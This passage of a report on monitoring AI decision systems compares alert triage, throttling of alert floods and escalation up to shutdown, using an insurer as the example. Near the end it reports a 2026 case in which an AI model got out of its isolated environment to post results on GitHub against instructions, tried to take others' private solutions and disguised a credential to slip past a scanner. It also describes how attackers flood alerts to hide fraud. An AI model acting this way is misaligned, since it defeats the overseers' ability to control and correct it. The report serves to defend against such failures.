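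A group may hide an alert that doesn't belong in it. If the insurer grouped alerts only by region, a fraudulent payment during a hailstorm could end up in a list of 300 harmless hail claims. The grouping rule should use features that point to a common cause, and an unusually large payment should stay separate.

Some rules produce alerts that never lead to action. To find these rules, the insurer needs a record of what happened after each alert. The security centre in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) links alerts to incident numbers, which lets it count how many incidents each rule detected.

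A rule that has produced only false alerts may still be useful. After 20 false alerts, up to about 14% of its future alerts could still plausibly be real. After 200, the figure is about 1.5%. A rule meant to detect a rare disaster might go years without a true alert and still be worth keeping. The insurer should delete a rule that flags every claim above $5,000 before deleting one that checks whether the detector is still receiving data.

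### AlertGuardian

Software can also sort alerts before people see them. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, describe such a system at a large internet company that they call Company-X. Several of them work at Tencent, which sponsored the research. The system handles alerts about cloud services, not AI decisions, and works in three stages:

1. A small model removes noise. The developers add an artificial alert that fires every minute, and the model discards real alerts whose pattern resembles it.
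2. A language model reads the remaining alerts from each minute, together with internal documents and past incident reports. If it decides that no action is necessary, it sends nothing. Otherwise, it writes one summary with a likely cause and a proposed fix.
3. A group of language-model agents suggests changes to rules that cause noise, and engineers decide whether to accept them.

On one gaming platform, the first stage cut alerts from about 300,000 a day to 15,000. Reading each of those for ten minutes would still take 2,500 hours a day, so the summaries are essential. When the platform piloted the full system, the average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21.

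AlertGuardian's developers evaluated their own system by comparing recovery times before and after its introduction, without a control group. Other improvements to the platform during the same period could have contributed to the drop. Average recovery time could also have fallen because staff recorded more small incidents. The drop is large enough to suggest a real benefit, but AlertGuardian may not have caused all of it.

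The paper gives less information about what the filter missed. It reports an F1 score of 0.92 for critical alerts on the platform, which combines precision with recall, the share of critical alerts that the filter kept. With that score, recall could be anywhere from 85% to 100%, so the filter may have discarded up to 15% of critical alerts. Ndichu and colleagues give 2% as a typical limit for security filters in live use. The developers also identified critical alerts from engineers' incident reports, so an alert about a failure that nobody reported would count as noise.

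A filter that discards constant alerts as noise has a particular weakness in AI monitoring, because it could discard an alert about a failure that never stops. If the insurer's error rate stayed at 4% for a week and the same alert fired every minute, the filter could treat that alert as noise.

Engineers across four services accepted 375 of the 1,174 suggested rule changes, or 32%. They accepted about 81% of the proposals to merge duplicate rules, but only about 11% of those that depended on time, such as ignoring an alert during nightly maintenance. Firms can probably automate the search for duplicates sooner than they can let software decide when an alert is safe to ignore.

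### Whether filters hide real failures

Any filter will sometimes discard an alert about a real failure, but overloaded operators would also miss some of these alerts without it. With only 15 shifts a day, the insurer's operators would leave about 34 of 99 true alerts unread, so a filter that discarded two or three would be a large improvement.

Some automatic triage would miss more true alerts than the insurer's overloaded operators. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 security alerts. The model could search the surrounding records before it closed or escalated each alert. They tried five common ways of organising the work, and all five missed at least 40.4% of the alerts linked to attacks. At that rate, the insurer would miss 40 of its 99 true alerts.

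The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. Of the 602 attack alerts missed across the five methods, 211 followed investigations that found no records. The model may have searched in the wrong place. A claims system could make the same mistake by closing an alert because it found no complaint from a customer who hadn't yet received the letter.

The researchers then built AIDA, a design in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. At the same error rates, it would send the insurer's operators about 107 alerts a day instead of 1,098 and would miss three true ones.

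Those rates may not carry over to other work. The researchers designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts used to test it. Those alerts all came from one simulated four-day attack scenario, and two kinds of website scanning accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The result shows that a triage system's design can matter a great deal, but not how well AIDA would handle claims.

Filters can also grow more permissive over the years. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. When a rule causes too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a certain situation. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% of the exclusions were still in force after three years. They lasted just as long when the rule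 was the only one in the collection that covered a type of attack.

An old exclusion may still be correct, but nobody has the job of checking. An attacker without special access could also exploit 64% of the exclusions based on file locations by choosing the right filename. The insurer would create a similar gap if it set a detector to ignore invoices from a trusted garage, because a fraudster could put that garage's name on an invoice. An expiry date on every exclusion would force someone to decide whether to renew it.

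### Checking the triage system

An AI triage system can also fail. After a supplier update, it might start closing true alerts, and operators would notice only that their queue had fewer alerts.

The system that closes alerts is easier for the insurer to monitor than the claims system because it makes about 1,100 decisions a day instead of 100,000. If it performed as well as AIDA, it would close about 991 alerts a day, 3 of them wrongly. Operators could review 50 of the closed alerts each day in a little over one shift, and would normally find a mistake about once a week. If the system began wrongly closing 40 alerts a day, they would find about two mistakes a day. Reviewing this sample and handling the alerts left open would take between three and four shifts a day, instead of the 23 needed to handle every alert.

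Planted cases would give a faster answer, as they do for the claims system. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes the same method for security centres, using artificial attacks. The insurer could add 20 alerts a day about invented dangerous payments and count how many reach an operator. This would test the operators as well as the software, but staff would have to keep changing the cases so that neither learned to recognise them.

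Having the triage model review its own work isn't a substitute for either check. In one method Tsegai and colleagues tested, self-review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. AIDA's separate judge corrected 31 proposed decisions without reversing a correct one.

The insurer can also limit which alerts the triage system may close. If an instruction hidden in a repair bill misled the claims model, it might also mislead the triage model, since both would read the bill. The insurer could let the system close alerts about denials, which it can reverse later, but require a person to close any alert about a large payment before the 6 p.m. transfer.

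## Throttling alerts during a burst

An alert flood is a burst of alerts that arrive faster than operators can read them. A single fault can cause a flood by accident, and an attacker can cause one deliberately to hide something else. Throttling limits how many alerts reach operators in a given time. It can keep a team working during a flood, but a crude limit may discard an important alert.

### How floods start and what they do

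The most serious failures in security monitoring come from sudden surges in alerts rather than the usual daily volume, according to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026).

Accidental floods of alerts are common in large computer systems. At the internet company in the AlertGuardian study, Yu and colleagues found that more than 70% of over 200 systems each averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day. The insurer could have the same problem if its fraud check lost its connection to a database, retried thousands of times a minute and raised an alert after every failed attempt. Operators would need only the first of these alerts, even though all of them would be correct.

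For process plants, IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives the example of an alarm flood that starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. In July 1994, operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. According to the consultancy exida, they missed one that warned of a high level in the flare system, which burns off excess gas. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, describes a barrage of alarms that lasted five hours.

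Attackers can produce the same effect on purpose. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe a tool called Stick, which caused alarm in the press in 2001. It read the public rules of Snort, a free program that detects network attacks, and sent traffic designed to match them. Each fake attack triggered an alert, and random source addresses made the traffic hard to block. They list three possible effects:

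- The detector's storage fills up, so it can't record anything more.
- The detector raises more alerts than it can process, so it loses some or stops working.
- The analyst can no longer tell real attacks from false ones.

A fraudster could use a burst of alerts to hide a theft from the insurer. Suppose he submits 5,000 fake repair bills a minute from 5.50 p.m. to 6 p.m., each with a hidden instruction obvious enough to set off the prompt-injection detector. At 5.55, the claims system approves a $50,000 payment to a bank account that he changed that morning. A different detector raises an alert about the new account, but 50,000 other alerts arrive in the same ten minutes, and the bank transfers the money at 6 p.m.

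One defence is to make each false alert harder for the attacker to trigger. Snort's developers programmed it to ignore traffic outside an established connection, so an attacker had to send at least three messages instead of one and find a machine on the network that would reply. The insurer could reject any bill without a valid policy number before it reaches a detector. These checks only reduce the problem, because some network attacks fit into a single message and a fraudster may have stolen thousands of policy numbers.

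### How a token bucket works

The token bucket is a simple throttling algorithm that allows a short burst and then a steady rate. Networks use it to control traffic, and chat services use it to stop one person from flooding a conversation. It has two settings: the bucket size, which is the most tokens it can hold, and the token rate, which is how quickly new tokens arrive. It works as follows:

1. The bucket starts full.
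2. New tokens arrive at the token rate. If the bucket is full, the algorithm discards them.
3. When an alert arrives and the bucket contains a token, the algorithm removes one token and sends the alert.
4. If the bucket is empty, the algorithm withholds the alert.

The settings determine the most alerts that operators can receive in a given time:

alerts sent ≤ bucket size + token rate × time

Suppose the insurer uses one bucket for all its alerts, with a size of 20 and a rate of 2 a minute. Its usual 1,098 alerts a day are fewer than one a minute, so the bucket is nearly always full and withholds nothing. If a hailstorm sets off 15 alerts in one minute, all 15 get through, whereas a strict limit of 2 a minute would withhold 13 of them.

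The fraudster's flood uses up the first 20 tokens in a quarter of a second. After that, 2 alerts get through each minute. By six o'clock, operators have received 40 alerts and the algorithm has withheld 49,960. The bucket then needs ten quiet minutes to refill, so only 6 tokens would be available if a second flood began at 6.03.

Even 40 alerts can be too many. *SherAgent* (2026), which presents an automated system for investigating attacks, reports from a user study that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. At that speed, 40 different alerts would take about 7 to 13 hours. Forty copies of the same alert would take much less time, but operators would still have to look at them to recognize them as copies.

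The token rate should therefore depend on the number of staff. Eight operators can handle only 0.8 alerts a minute, and a sustained rate of 2 alerts a minute would need 20 operators. The limit on bucket size can be looser because a backlog of 20 alerts is manageable if a quiet period follows.

Process plants set a stricter limit for emergencies. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites the EEMUA 191 guide, which allows fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. A bucket of 5, refilled at 0.4 a minute, would meet that limit because it could send at most 9 alerts in that time. Practice can be far from the guide. According to the same page, investigators once counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift at Esso's Longford gas plant.

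### The alert that one shared bucket loses

With a single bucket, the alert about the $50,000 payment has a 1 in 2,500 (0.04%) chance of reaching anyone. A new token arrives every 30 seconds, and the first alert after that uses it. In the same 30 seconds, 2,500 alerts arrive.

A bigger bucket doesn't improve that chance. If it held 200 tokens, the flood would use them all in 2.4 seconds, long before the payment alert arrived. Raising the rate to 20 a minute would increase the chance to 0.4%, but operators would also receive ten times as many useless alerts per minute during the flood.

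It would help more if the detector repeated the payment alert every minute until someone acknowledged it. Soon after the flood ended, tokens would accumulate and one of the repeats would get through, so the flood would only delay the alert. However, the attacker decides how long the flood lasts, and he only has to continue until the money leaves at six.

Tedesco and Aickelin also warn that throttling by itself may drop important alerts and help an attacker hide. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts create the same weakness when they use blanket suppression rules to cope with poor alerts.

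### Using an attack graph to protect important alerts

Tedesco and Aickelin's solution is to put a separate token bucket at each step of an attack that the defenders consider possible. They represent these steps in an attack graph, a diagram that shows how one successful action makes another possible. Some points in the graph are exploits, each defined by a weakness, an attacking machine and a target machine. Others are conditions, such as control of a server. Lines connect each exploit to the conditions it needs and those it creates.

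For the insurer, one path through such a graph might begin with a stolen customer password. The fraudster uses it to change the customer's bank details, then submits a large claim, and the system approves the payment. Thousands of honest customers change their bank details every year, so an alert about this step means little by itself, but it suggests fraud when combined with alerts about the password and the large claim.

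When an alert arrives, the software finds its place in the graph and looks for earlier alerts that would have made this step possible. If one is missing, the software can treat it as overlooked by the detector and continue the search. It stores only the latest alert at each point, which also keeps a flood of alerts at one point from displacing those at others. Software that kept only the last 10,000 alerts would lose the one about the stolen password after two minutes of fake repair bills.

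Each exploit has its own token bucket between the detector and the output, so a flood of alerts about one exploit uses up only that exploit's tokens, and alerts about other steps still get through. Withholding repeat alerts about the same step does little harm because the first alert has already marked that step in the graph.

Some alerts don't match anything in the graph. Discarding them could hide an attack the defenders hadn't thought of, so Tedesco and Aickelin took the more cautious option and gave each detection rule behind such alerts its own bucket.

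Their method also counts the alerts it withholds. When a bucket has a token again, the software outputs one alert with the number of repeats, much as Unix system logs show "last message repeated N times." This treats all alerts in a bucket as identical. If the insurer had only one bucket, its software might show that a prompt injection alert repeated 2,499 times when one of those repeats was the alert about the payment.

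### What the tests measured

Tedesco and Aickelin tested the method on network traffic recorded at a hacking contest. The recording contained a flood of about 7,343 packets a second, and the detector, Firestorm, used about 1,600 rules. They compared the attack-graph software alone with a version that added token buckets, each with a size of 20 and a rate of 2 alerts a second. They ran each version three times and averaged the results.

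A second paper by Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, describes a simpler version without the attack graph. Its latest references are from 2003, so it was probably written first, despite its date. Its test recording contained 587,482 packets in 80 seconds, the same rate of 7,343 a second, so both tests probably used the same flood.

| | Test with the attack graph (2008) | Simpler version (2013) |
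|---|---|---|
| Where the buckets apply | Each exploit, and each rule outside the graph | All alerts about fragmented packets |
| Token rate and bucket size | 2 a second, 20 | 1 a second, 10 |
| Alerts without and with throttling | 300,741 and 696 | 300,299 and 109 |
| Size of the log without and with throttling | 475 MB and 1.1 MB | 472 MB and 0.2 MB |
| Fall in run time | 31% | 38% |
| Fall in processor time | 7% | 17% |

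Run time fell much more than processor time because the detector spent less time waiting to write alerts to the disk. The 2013 text reports a 60% fall in run time, but its measurements show a fall from 81.3 to 50.3 seconds, which is 38%. The 60% figure is probably how much longer the run took without throttling.

These results show that throttling can protect a detector and its storage, but the settings were much too loose to keep a person from being overloaded. At ten minutes each, the 696 alerts that got through in 2008 would take 116 hours to investigate. Tedesco and Aickelin call their settings rather arbitrary and suggest basing them on the operator's experience of the network's normal alert rate.

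Neither test involved operators, so neither measured whether they would find a real attack during the flood. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) say in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, a companion paper on the attack-graph test, that the recording "contains no scenarios", meaning no attacks with several connected steps. They added artificial points to the graph so that the software had something to process. They concluded from how the algorithm works that the method keeps key attacks from being missed, but they didn't test this. Their reasoning is sound if the graph is complete and each bucket contains only similar alerts, but an attacker has reason to look for cases where this isn't true.

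The "adaptive" version sends every alert in quiet periods and drops or compresses alerts when the bucket runs out, but its settings stay fixed. Its most useful addition is a way to withhold alerts without losing information about them. For each repeat, the software stores only the time since the previous one. The operator sees a single alert with a count and can expand it to see every repeat. Tedesco and Aickelin calculated that this would have reduced the 472 MB log to about 0.75 MB, compared with 5.4 MB for gzip, a common compression program.

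This loses no information if the alerts are identical. If an attacker varies the source address or the contents, the software has to either store those differences too or discard them. The fraudster's bills might have different names, amounts and garages, and an investigator would later want all three.

### Separate buckets and an overall limit

Giving each type of alert its own bucket solves the insurer's immediate problem. The flood empties the bucket for prompt injection but leaves the one for changed bank accounts full, so the payment alert gets through at 5.55 and an operator has five minutes to stop the transfer.

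But the number of messages now grows with the number of alert types. If the insurer had 200 detectors, each with a bucket of 20 and a rate of 2 a minute, operators could receive 8,000 alerts in ten minutes. Tedesco and Aickelin's first test probably shows this effect on a small scale. If the buckets followed the recording's clock, each could have sent at most 180 alerts in 80 seconds, so sending 696 alerts would have taken at least four buckets.

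It is safer to define alert types by things the fraudster can't easily change, such as which detector raised the alert and which part of the claims process it concerns. If the insurer instead created a bucket for each claimant, he could use a new name on every bill. Each name would come with its own 20 tokens, so all 50,000 alerts would get through.

The insurer therefore needs an overall limit as well, with some room that only severe alerts can use. The table shows one possible arrangement.

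| Bucket | Size | Rate | Most alerts in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each type of ordinary alert | 3 | 1 every 10 minutes | 4 |
| All ordinary alerts together | 15 | 1.5 a minute | 30 |
| Severe alerts only | 5 | 0.5 a minute | 10 |

An ordinary alert must take a token from the bucket for its type, then one from the bucket shared by all ordinary alerts. If alerts took the shared token first, the flood would empty the shared bucket before the limit on each type had any effect. The bucket for each type must also be much smaller than the shared one, or a single type could still empty it. With these settings, the fraudster's flood produces 4 alerts in ten minutes. He would have to trigger at least five types at once to empty the shared bucket immediately, and even then a severe alert would get through.

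In the 2013 paper, Tedesco and Aickelin suggest the ideal scheme would probably have several levels like this, but they don't build or test one.

Reserving room for severe alerts only helps if the attacker can't fill it. Suppose the insurer treated every claim above $20,000 as severe. The fraudster could write $50,000 on each fake bill, and if he set off 100 severe alerts a minute, a real one would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through. Severity should instead depend on facts that are hard to fake, such as whether the system has approved a payment that is about to leave for a new account, which few people can make happen.

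### Attacks on operators' attention

A flood can work without thousands of alerts. An attacker who knows how many the team can handle could send just enough convincing ones to keep everyone busy. In *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, Huang and Zhu (2021) study this kind of attack, which uses fake attacks to exhaust operators' attention and hide a real one. They argue that ordinary severity levels are not enough against an attacker who designs the flood for a particular team.

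In one mathematical model, an operator needs uninterrupted time to decide whether an alert is real. Without help, she turns to each new alert as it arrives and may never finish assessing the previous one. The proposed remedy is to highlight only some alerts, such as every second or third, and make the rest inconspicuous. This gives her more time for each highlighted alert, but nobody examines the others.

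An example using the model's assumptions shows the trade-off. Suppose alerts arrive at random, five minutes apart on average, and each takes the operator ten minutes to handle.

| Alerts highlighted | Chance of finishing a highlighted alert | Alerts finished per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 1.6 |
| Every second | 41% | 2.4 |
| Every third | 68% | 2.7 |
| Every fourth | 86% | 2.6 |
| Every fifth | 95% | 2.3 |

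The operator finishes the most work if she ignores two alerts out of three. Huang and Zhu found a similar pattern in their simulations, where risk first fell and then rose as the software hid more alerts. They call this the law of rational risk-reduction inattention. It didn't hold when the penalty for leaving an alert unexamined was much larger than the benefit of a correct decision. In that case, risk was lowest when the operator examined as many alerts as possible, even if she examined them poorly.

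The result depends heavily on the assumptions that more time leads to better decisions and that every new alert interrupts work on the last. Huang and Zhu used simulated operators. A real operator might ignore new alerts until she had finished with the current one, in which case hiding them would help less.

The model also highlights alerts by count, regardless of their content. That is reasonable for studying attention but would work poorly during the fraudster's flood of alerts, because if the software highlighted one alert in 5,000, the payment alert would almost certainly stay hidden. The insurer could instead apply the main idea by holding ordinary alerts until the operator finishes her current one and letting severe alerts interrupt her.

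### Choosing a method

Token buckets are one of several ways to limit alerts. The table compares how five of these methods handle the same flood. It assumes that one limit covers all alerts and that the payment alert arrives at minute five and doesn't repeat.

| Method | Example of a setting | What operators receive in ten minutes | What happens to the payment alert | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
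| Fixed cooldown | After each alert, send nothing for ten minutes | 1 alert | The software withholds it | Even a few unrelated alerts can block each other |
| Token bucket | Size 20, rate 2 a minute | 40 alerts | It has a 0.04% chance of getting through | The most frequent alert takes nearly every token |
| Merging duplicates | Combine alerts from the same detector with the same cause | 1 alert with a rising count, plus the payment alert | It arrives at once | An attacker can vary the details to prevent a match |
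| Periodic summary | List every type and its count every ten minutes | 1 message | It arrives five minutes late | Money may already have left |
| Adaptive limit | Allow less as volume rises above normal | Depends on the settings | It may get through only if its type has a separate limit | An attacker can raise the volume slowly until it seems normal |

Merging duplicates works best against accidental floods, which usually consist of the same alert repeated many times. NeuralTrust's *Alerts*, the documentation for a product that monitors AI systems, describes how the product combines repeated matches for one rule and one entity, such as a user or an application, into a single alert with a count and the times of the first and last match. This would reduce the alerts from the failed database connection to one. It would work against the fraudster only if the insurer merged alerts by detector,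 since he could use a different name on each bill.

A periodic summary suits information that nobody needs to act on immediately. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes software that controls a company's use of several language models. The software sends a user one email when she crosses a usage threshold, instead of one for every later request, and sends each manager one summary at the end of the period. These are notices about usage limits, so they don't show how well summaries work for failures.

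The insurer could combine the methods by first merging similar alerts, so that 50,000 matching ones need only a few tokens. Separate buckets would then limit the rest, and a summary every ten minutes would list the alerts they withheld. A fixed cooldown can reasonably replace a token bucket where one alert of a type is enough, as with a full disk. An adaptive limit is harder to justify because staff can't easily predict what it will withhold in an unusual situation, which is when they most need to know.

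### Rules for a safe limit

The limit should apply to the messages that operators receive and never to the log. Tedesco and Aickelin had good reason to save storage, since their flood would have filled more than 21 GB an hour, but that is a small problem today. At the same 1.6 KB or so per alert, the insurer's 50,000 alerts would take up 79 MB. Without those records, the insurer couldn't later find out which bills were fake or whether the fraudster had tried anything else. After the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*. It could do so only because records of them still existed. The insurer should still keep the log on separate storage, so that an even larger flood can't stop the claims system or the detector.

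Operators also need to know how many alerts of each type the software has withheld. They can see from a total of 49,960 that the flood is large, but they need a list by type to spot the one alert about a changed bank account among 49,959 prompt injection alerts. The list should begin with the rarest types, or the payment alert may end up at the bottom of a long message. If the software can't send the list until ten minutes after the flood begins, the list will arrive too late for the 6 p.m. transfer, so the insurer can't rely on it to protect payments.

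The flood itself should trigger a severe alert, because it means that a detector has broken, many decisions have gone wrong at once or someone is attacking the system, all of which need an immediate response. The insurer could adapt the limits that process plants use. Allowing ten alerts per operator in ten minutes would give a threshold of 80 with eight operators on duty, compared with the usual total of about eight. The fraudster's flood would pass 80 within a second, and the alert about it could go out through a channel that no bucket controls.

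The flood alert should end at a lower level than it starts, such as 40 alerts in ten minutes. With only one threshold, a count hovering around 80 would keep starting and ending the flood alert, sending another message at each start. The alert should also include an instruction for the operator, such as to check all large payments due before the next transfer.

Alerts about harm that can't be reversed should be exempt from throttling. Elastic Security Labs, which expects attacks by AI agents to produce large numbers of alerts, similarly recommends tuning the noisy alerts about how an attack proceeds but keeping active those about stolen passwords and data leaving the network. Elastic sells security software, but the advice doesn't depend on its product. The July 19 alert at OpenAI is a reason to leave room for unusual alerts too. It concerned requests involving identities and access and at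 first seemed unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, so a filter that ranked alerts by their apparent link to a known incident could have put it near the bottom.

The list of exemptions has to be short, because the overall limit has no effect if every department at the insurer exempts its own alerts. Even with a short list, operators could get more exempt alerts than they can read before six o'clock. In that case, the software should hold the affected payments until someone has checked them, because dropping the alerts would let the money leave.

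### Whether this works for AI systems

No published study seems to have tested throttling on alerts from monitors of AI systems. The measurements of throttling come from network security and concern the detector's speed and storage. The refinery cases show that floods of alarms can do harm, but they don't establish that a token bucket would have prevented it.

The nearest work on AI systems, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), studies monitors that read the internal calculations of AI agents. Its method uses the threshold that catches the most bad actions while keeping false alarms below a set share of harmless ones. This doesn't limit how many alerts arrive at once. With a 1% limit on false alarms, a burst of 5,000 harmless requests a minute would still produce up to 50 false alerts a minute. The limit would also give little protection from an attacker who designed every request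 to set off the monitor.

The token bucket's arithmetic is the same for any kind of alert, but it is less safe to assume that similar alerts will share a bucket and different ones will go into separate buckets. A network detector with 1,600 fixed rules gives each alert a clear type, but a language model judge often writes its reasons in its own words or, like the coffee-ordering agent's judge, has too few categories. If the insurer's judge filed different problems under one heading, a harmless flood of complaints about tone could use up the tokens needed for an alert about a wrong payment.

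The insurer could easily test its own arrangement by replaying a normal day's alerts on a copy of the system, adding the 50,000 fake ones and planting 20 different real alerts at random times in the ten minutes. With one shared bucket, probably none of the 20 would get through. With separate buckets and reserved room, most should, and any that didn't would show which types the software had confused. A second run with operators at their desks would measure how many of the real alerts people notice in time to act, which Tedesco and Aickelin's tests left out.

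## From an alert to stopping the system

An operator who receives an alert can respond in many ways, from holding one payment to shutting down the whole system. Milder responses cause less disruption if the alert is false, so she can use them on weaker evidence. Every response needs preparation, and none reverses harm already done.

### Six responses

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues sorted the options for AI developers into five groups: limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, and finally shutdown. They expected developers to combine them. The table adapts this grouping to the insurer and lists the responses from mildest to most severe.

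| Response | At the insurer | What must be ready | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold single decisions | Keep a suspicious payment out of the 6 p.m. transfer | A queue, reviewers and a deadline for each review | Wrong decisions that no detector flagged |
| Slow the system | Process half as many claims an hour | An adjustable speed limit and a list of urgent claims | The error rate stays the same |
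| Withdraw a tool or permission | Let the system recommend payments but not issue them | Separate permissions that staff can revoke at once | Money already sent and data already copied |
| Return to an earlier version | Reinstall the version from before nine o'clock | A stored copy that works with today's data | Drift, and attacks that also work on the old version |
| Hand over to staff | Send new claims to adjusters | Trained adjusters who can open files without the AI | A growing backlog |
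| Shut down | Stop all claims decisions | A switch outside the AI system and people with authority to use it | Letters already sent, and customers left waiting |

Halving the system's speed would cut the extra wrong decisions from 83 an hour to about 42, but every customer would wait longer. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer limits how many requests customers can make but exempts pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. The insurer could similarly exempt families who need a hotel after a house fire, provided an adjuster checks the decisions on their claims.

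Revoking a permission blocks only the route that staff know about. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials after the alert of July 5, 2026, but agents were back on the internet three days later.

Returning to an earlier version can make a failure worse. SiliconANGLE (2013) reports that when Knight Capital's trading system failed in 2012, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. The old, defective function then began running on those servers too. Knight had no procedures to guide its staff, who looked for the fault while the system kept trading. The insurer should test its old version on a test copy before needing to use it.

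Handing claims to staff slows the service. If 35 adjusters were available and each needed two minutes a claim, they would decide 1,050 claims an hour while 4,167 arrived. After four hours, about 12,500 customers would be waiting.

Shutting down a system can also cause harm. An agent that stops between cancelling a customer's old policy and starting the new one leaves her uninsured, so it needs safe points at which to stop. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model can break other companies' products and drive customers to competitors. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will hesitate more to withdraw models as more products depend on them. They recommend that developers arrange fallback systems and agree with customers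 in advance that the developer may restrict a model.

After any of these responses, the insurer still has to find the mistakes among the about 6,250 decisions its system made between 9.00 and 10.30. Checking them all at two minutes each would take about 208 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause costs money whether or not the alert is real, while the damage from waiting occurs only if it is. The operator should therefore pause when:

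probability that the alert is real > hourly cost of pausing ÷ hourly damage of a real failure

Suppose each extra wrong decision costs $500, including the customer's loss and the work of correcting it. At 83.3 extra wrong decisions an hour, a real failure costs about $41,700 an hour. If pausing costs $10,000 an hour, the threshold for pausing is a 24% probability of a real failure (10,000 ÷ 41,700). At a probability of 50%, waiting would cost an average of $20,850 an hour, about twice as much as pausing.

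The insurer has to count harm to customers as part of the damage. It saves money on many wrongful denials, so a calculation based only on its own accounts might never justify a pause. The insurer should count only the damage a pause would prevent, so wrong decisions already made are irrelevant to the choice.

A milder response can be better than a pause even when the probability is above 24%. Suppose running at half speed costs $3,000 an hour and prevents half the damage, about $20,800. Slowing down is worthwhile if the probability is above 14%. Pausing prevents another $20,800 in damage but costs another $7,000, so it is better than slowing down only above 34%. For a single suspicious payment of $50,000, a $20 review is worthwhile if the chance of losing the money is above 0.04%. The detector with 9% precision is therefore precise enough to justify holding payments for review, but not pausing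 the whole system.

The probability that an alert is real is harder to estimate than the costs. If 5 of the last 20 alerts were real, the insurer's best estimate is 25%, just above the threshold. But with so few alerts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. The operator can refine the estimate using what she knows about the current alert. For example, the probability is lower if a storm explains the denials and higher if the software was updated an hour earlier.

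Irreversible harm lowers the threshold for pausing. If the update also sends one customer's medical file to a stranger every hour, and the insurer values each leak at $200,000, the damage rises to about $241,700 an hour and the threshold falls to 4%. Without the leaks, if staff can fully correct each wrong decision the next day for $50, the failure does only about $4,200 of damage an hour. That is less than the pause costs, so under the rule, the firm would not pause even if the failure were certain.

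The $200,000 figure is based on a judgement about how bad a leak is, so the insurer should settle it before an incident, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. An action that does all its harm at once needs a check that can block it, because the hourly rule is unsuitable there.

### Automatic pause or human decision

In the 90-minute incident, half an hour passed between the detector firing and the system stopping. During that time, the update caused about 42 extra wrong decisions, worth about $20,800. An automatic pause would have prevented nearly all of them, but it would also stop the system for every false alert.

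Suppose each pause lasts half an hour while the operator investigates, and costs $5,000. If the detector raises one false alert a month, the automatic pause pays for itself as long as the detector also catches a real failure about once every three months. If there is only one real failure a year, the insurer would do better to leave the decision to the operator and train her to decide faster.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic restrictions where failures happen quickly, or where a firm wants to be sure it keeps to limits it set in advance. They recommend keeping a manual trigger for failures the monitor misses and for decisions that need careful thought. The insurer needs both, and any adjuster who notices a problem must be able to reach someone who can stop the system, without having to find an executive first.

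Firms can also combine the two methods by having software pause the system at once and a person then decide whether to restart it. This limits both the damage from a real failure and the length of an unnecessary pause, but it depends on the person checking carefully before restarting the system.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI adopted this combination after pausing internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes what led to the pause. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

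In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on included instructions to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to obtain other participants' private solutions and disguised a credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured this kind of behaviour.

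During the pause, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole instead of single steps. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, up to July 20.

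The account gives no numbers for the replay, so readers can't calculate a miss rate. OpenAI also judged the severity itself. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to stop, but it did no damage because it timed out. Someone deciding whether to restart a system should count that as a serious miss, since the next such command might run. A user also makes the final decision to continue a session, and the users in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands.

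The pause couldn't undo the GitHub post. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The post did little harm, but if it had contained confidential customer data, OpenAI couldn't have taken that back either.

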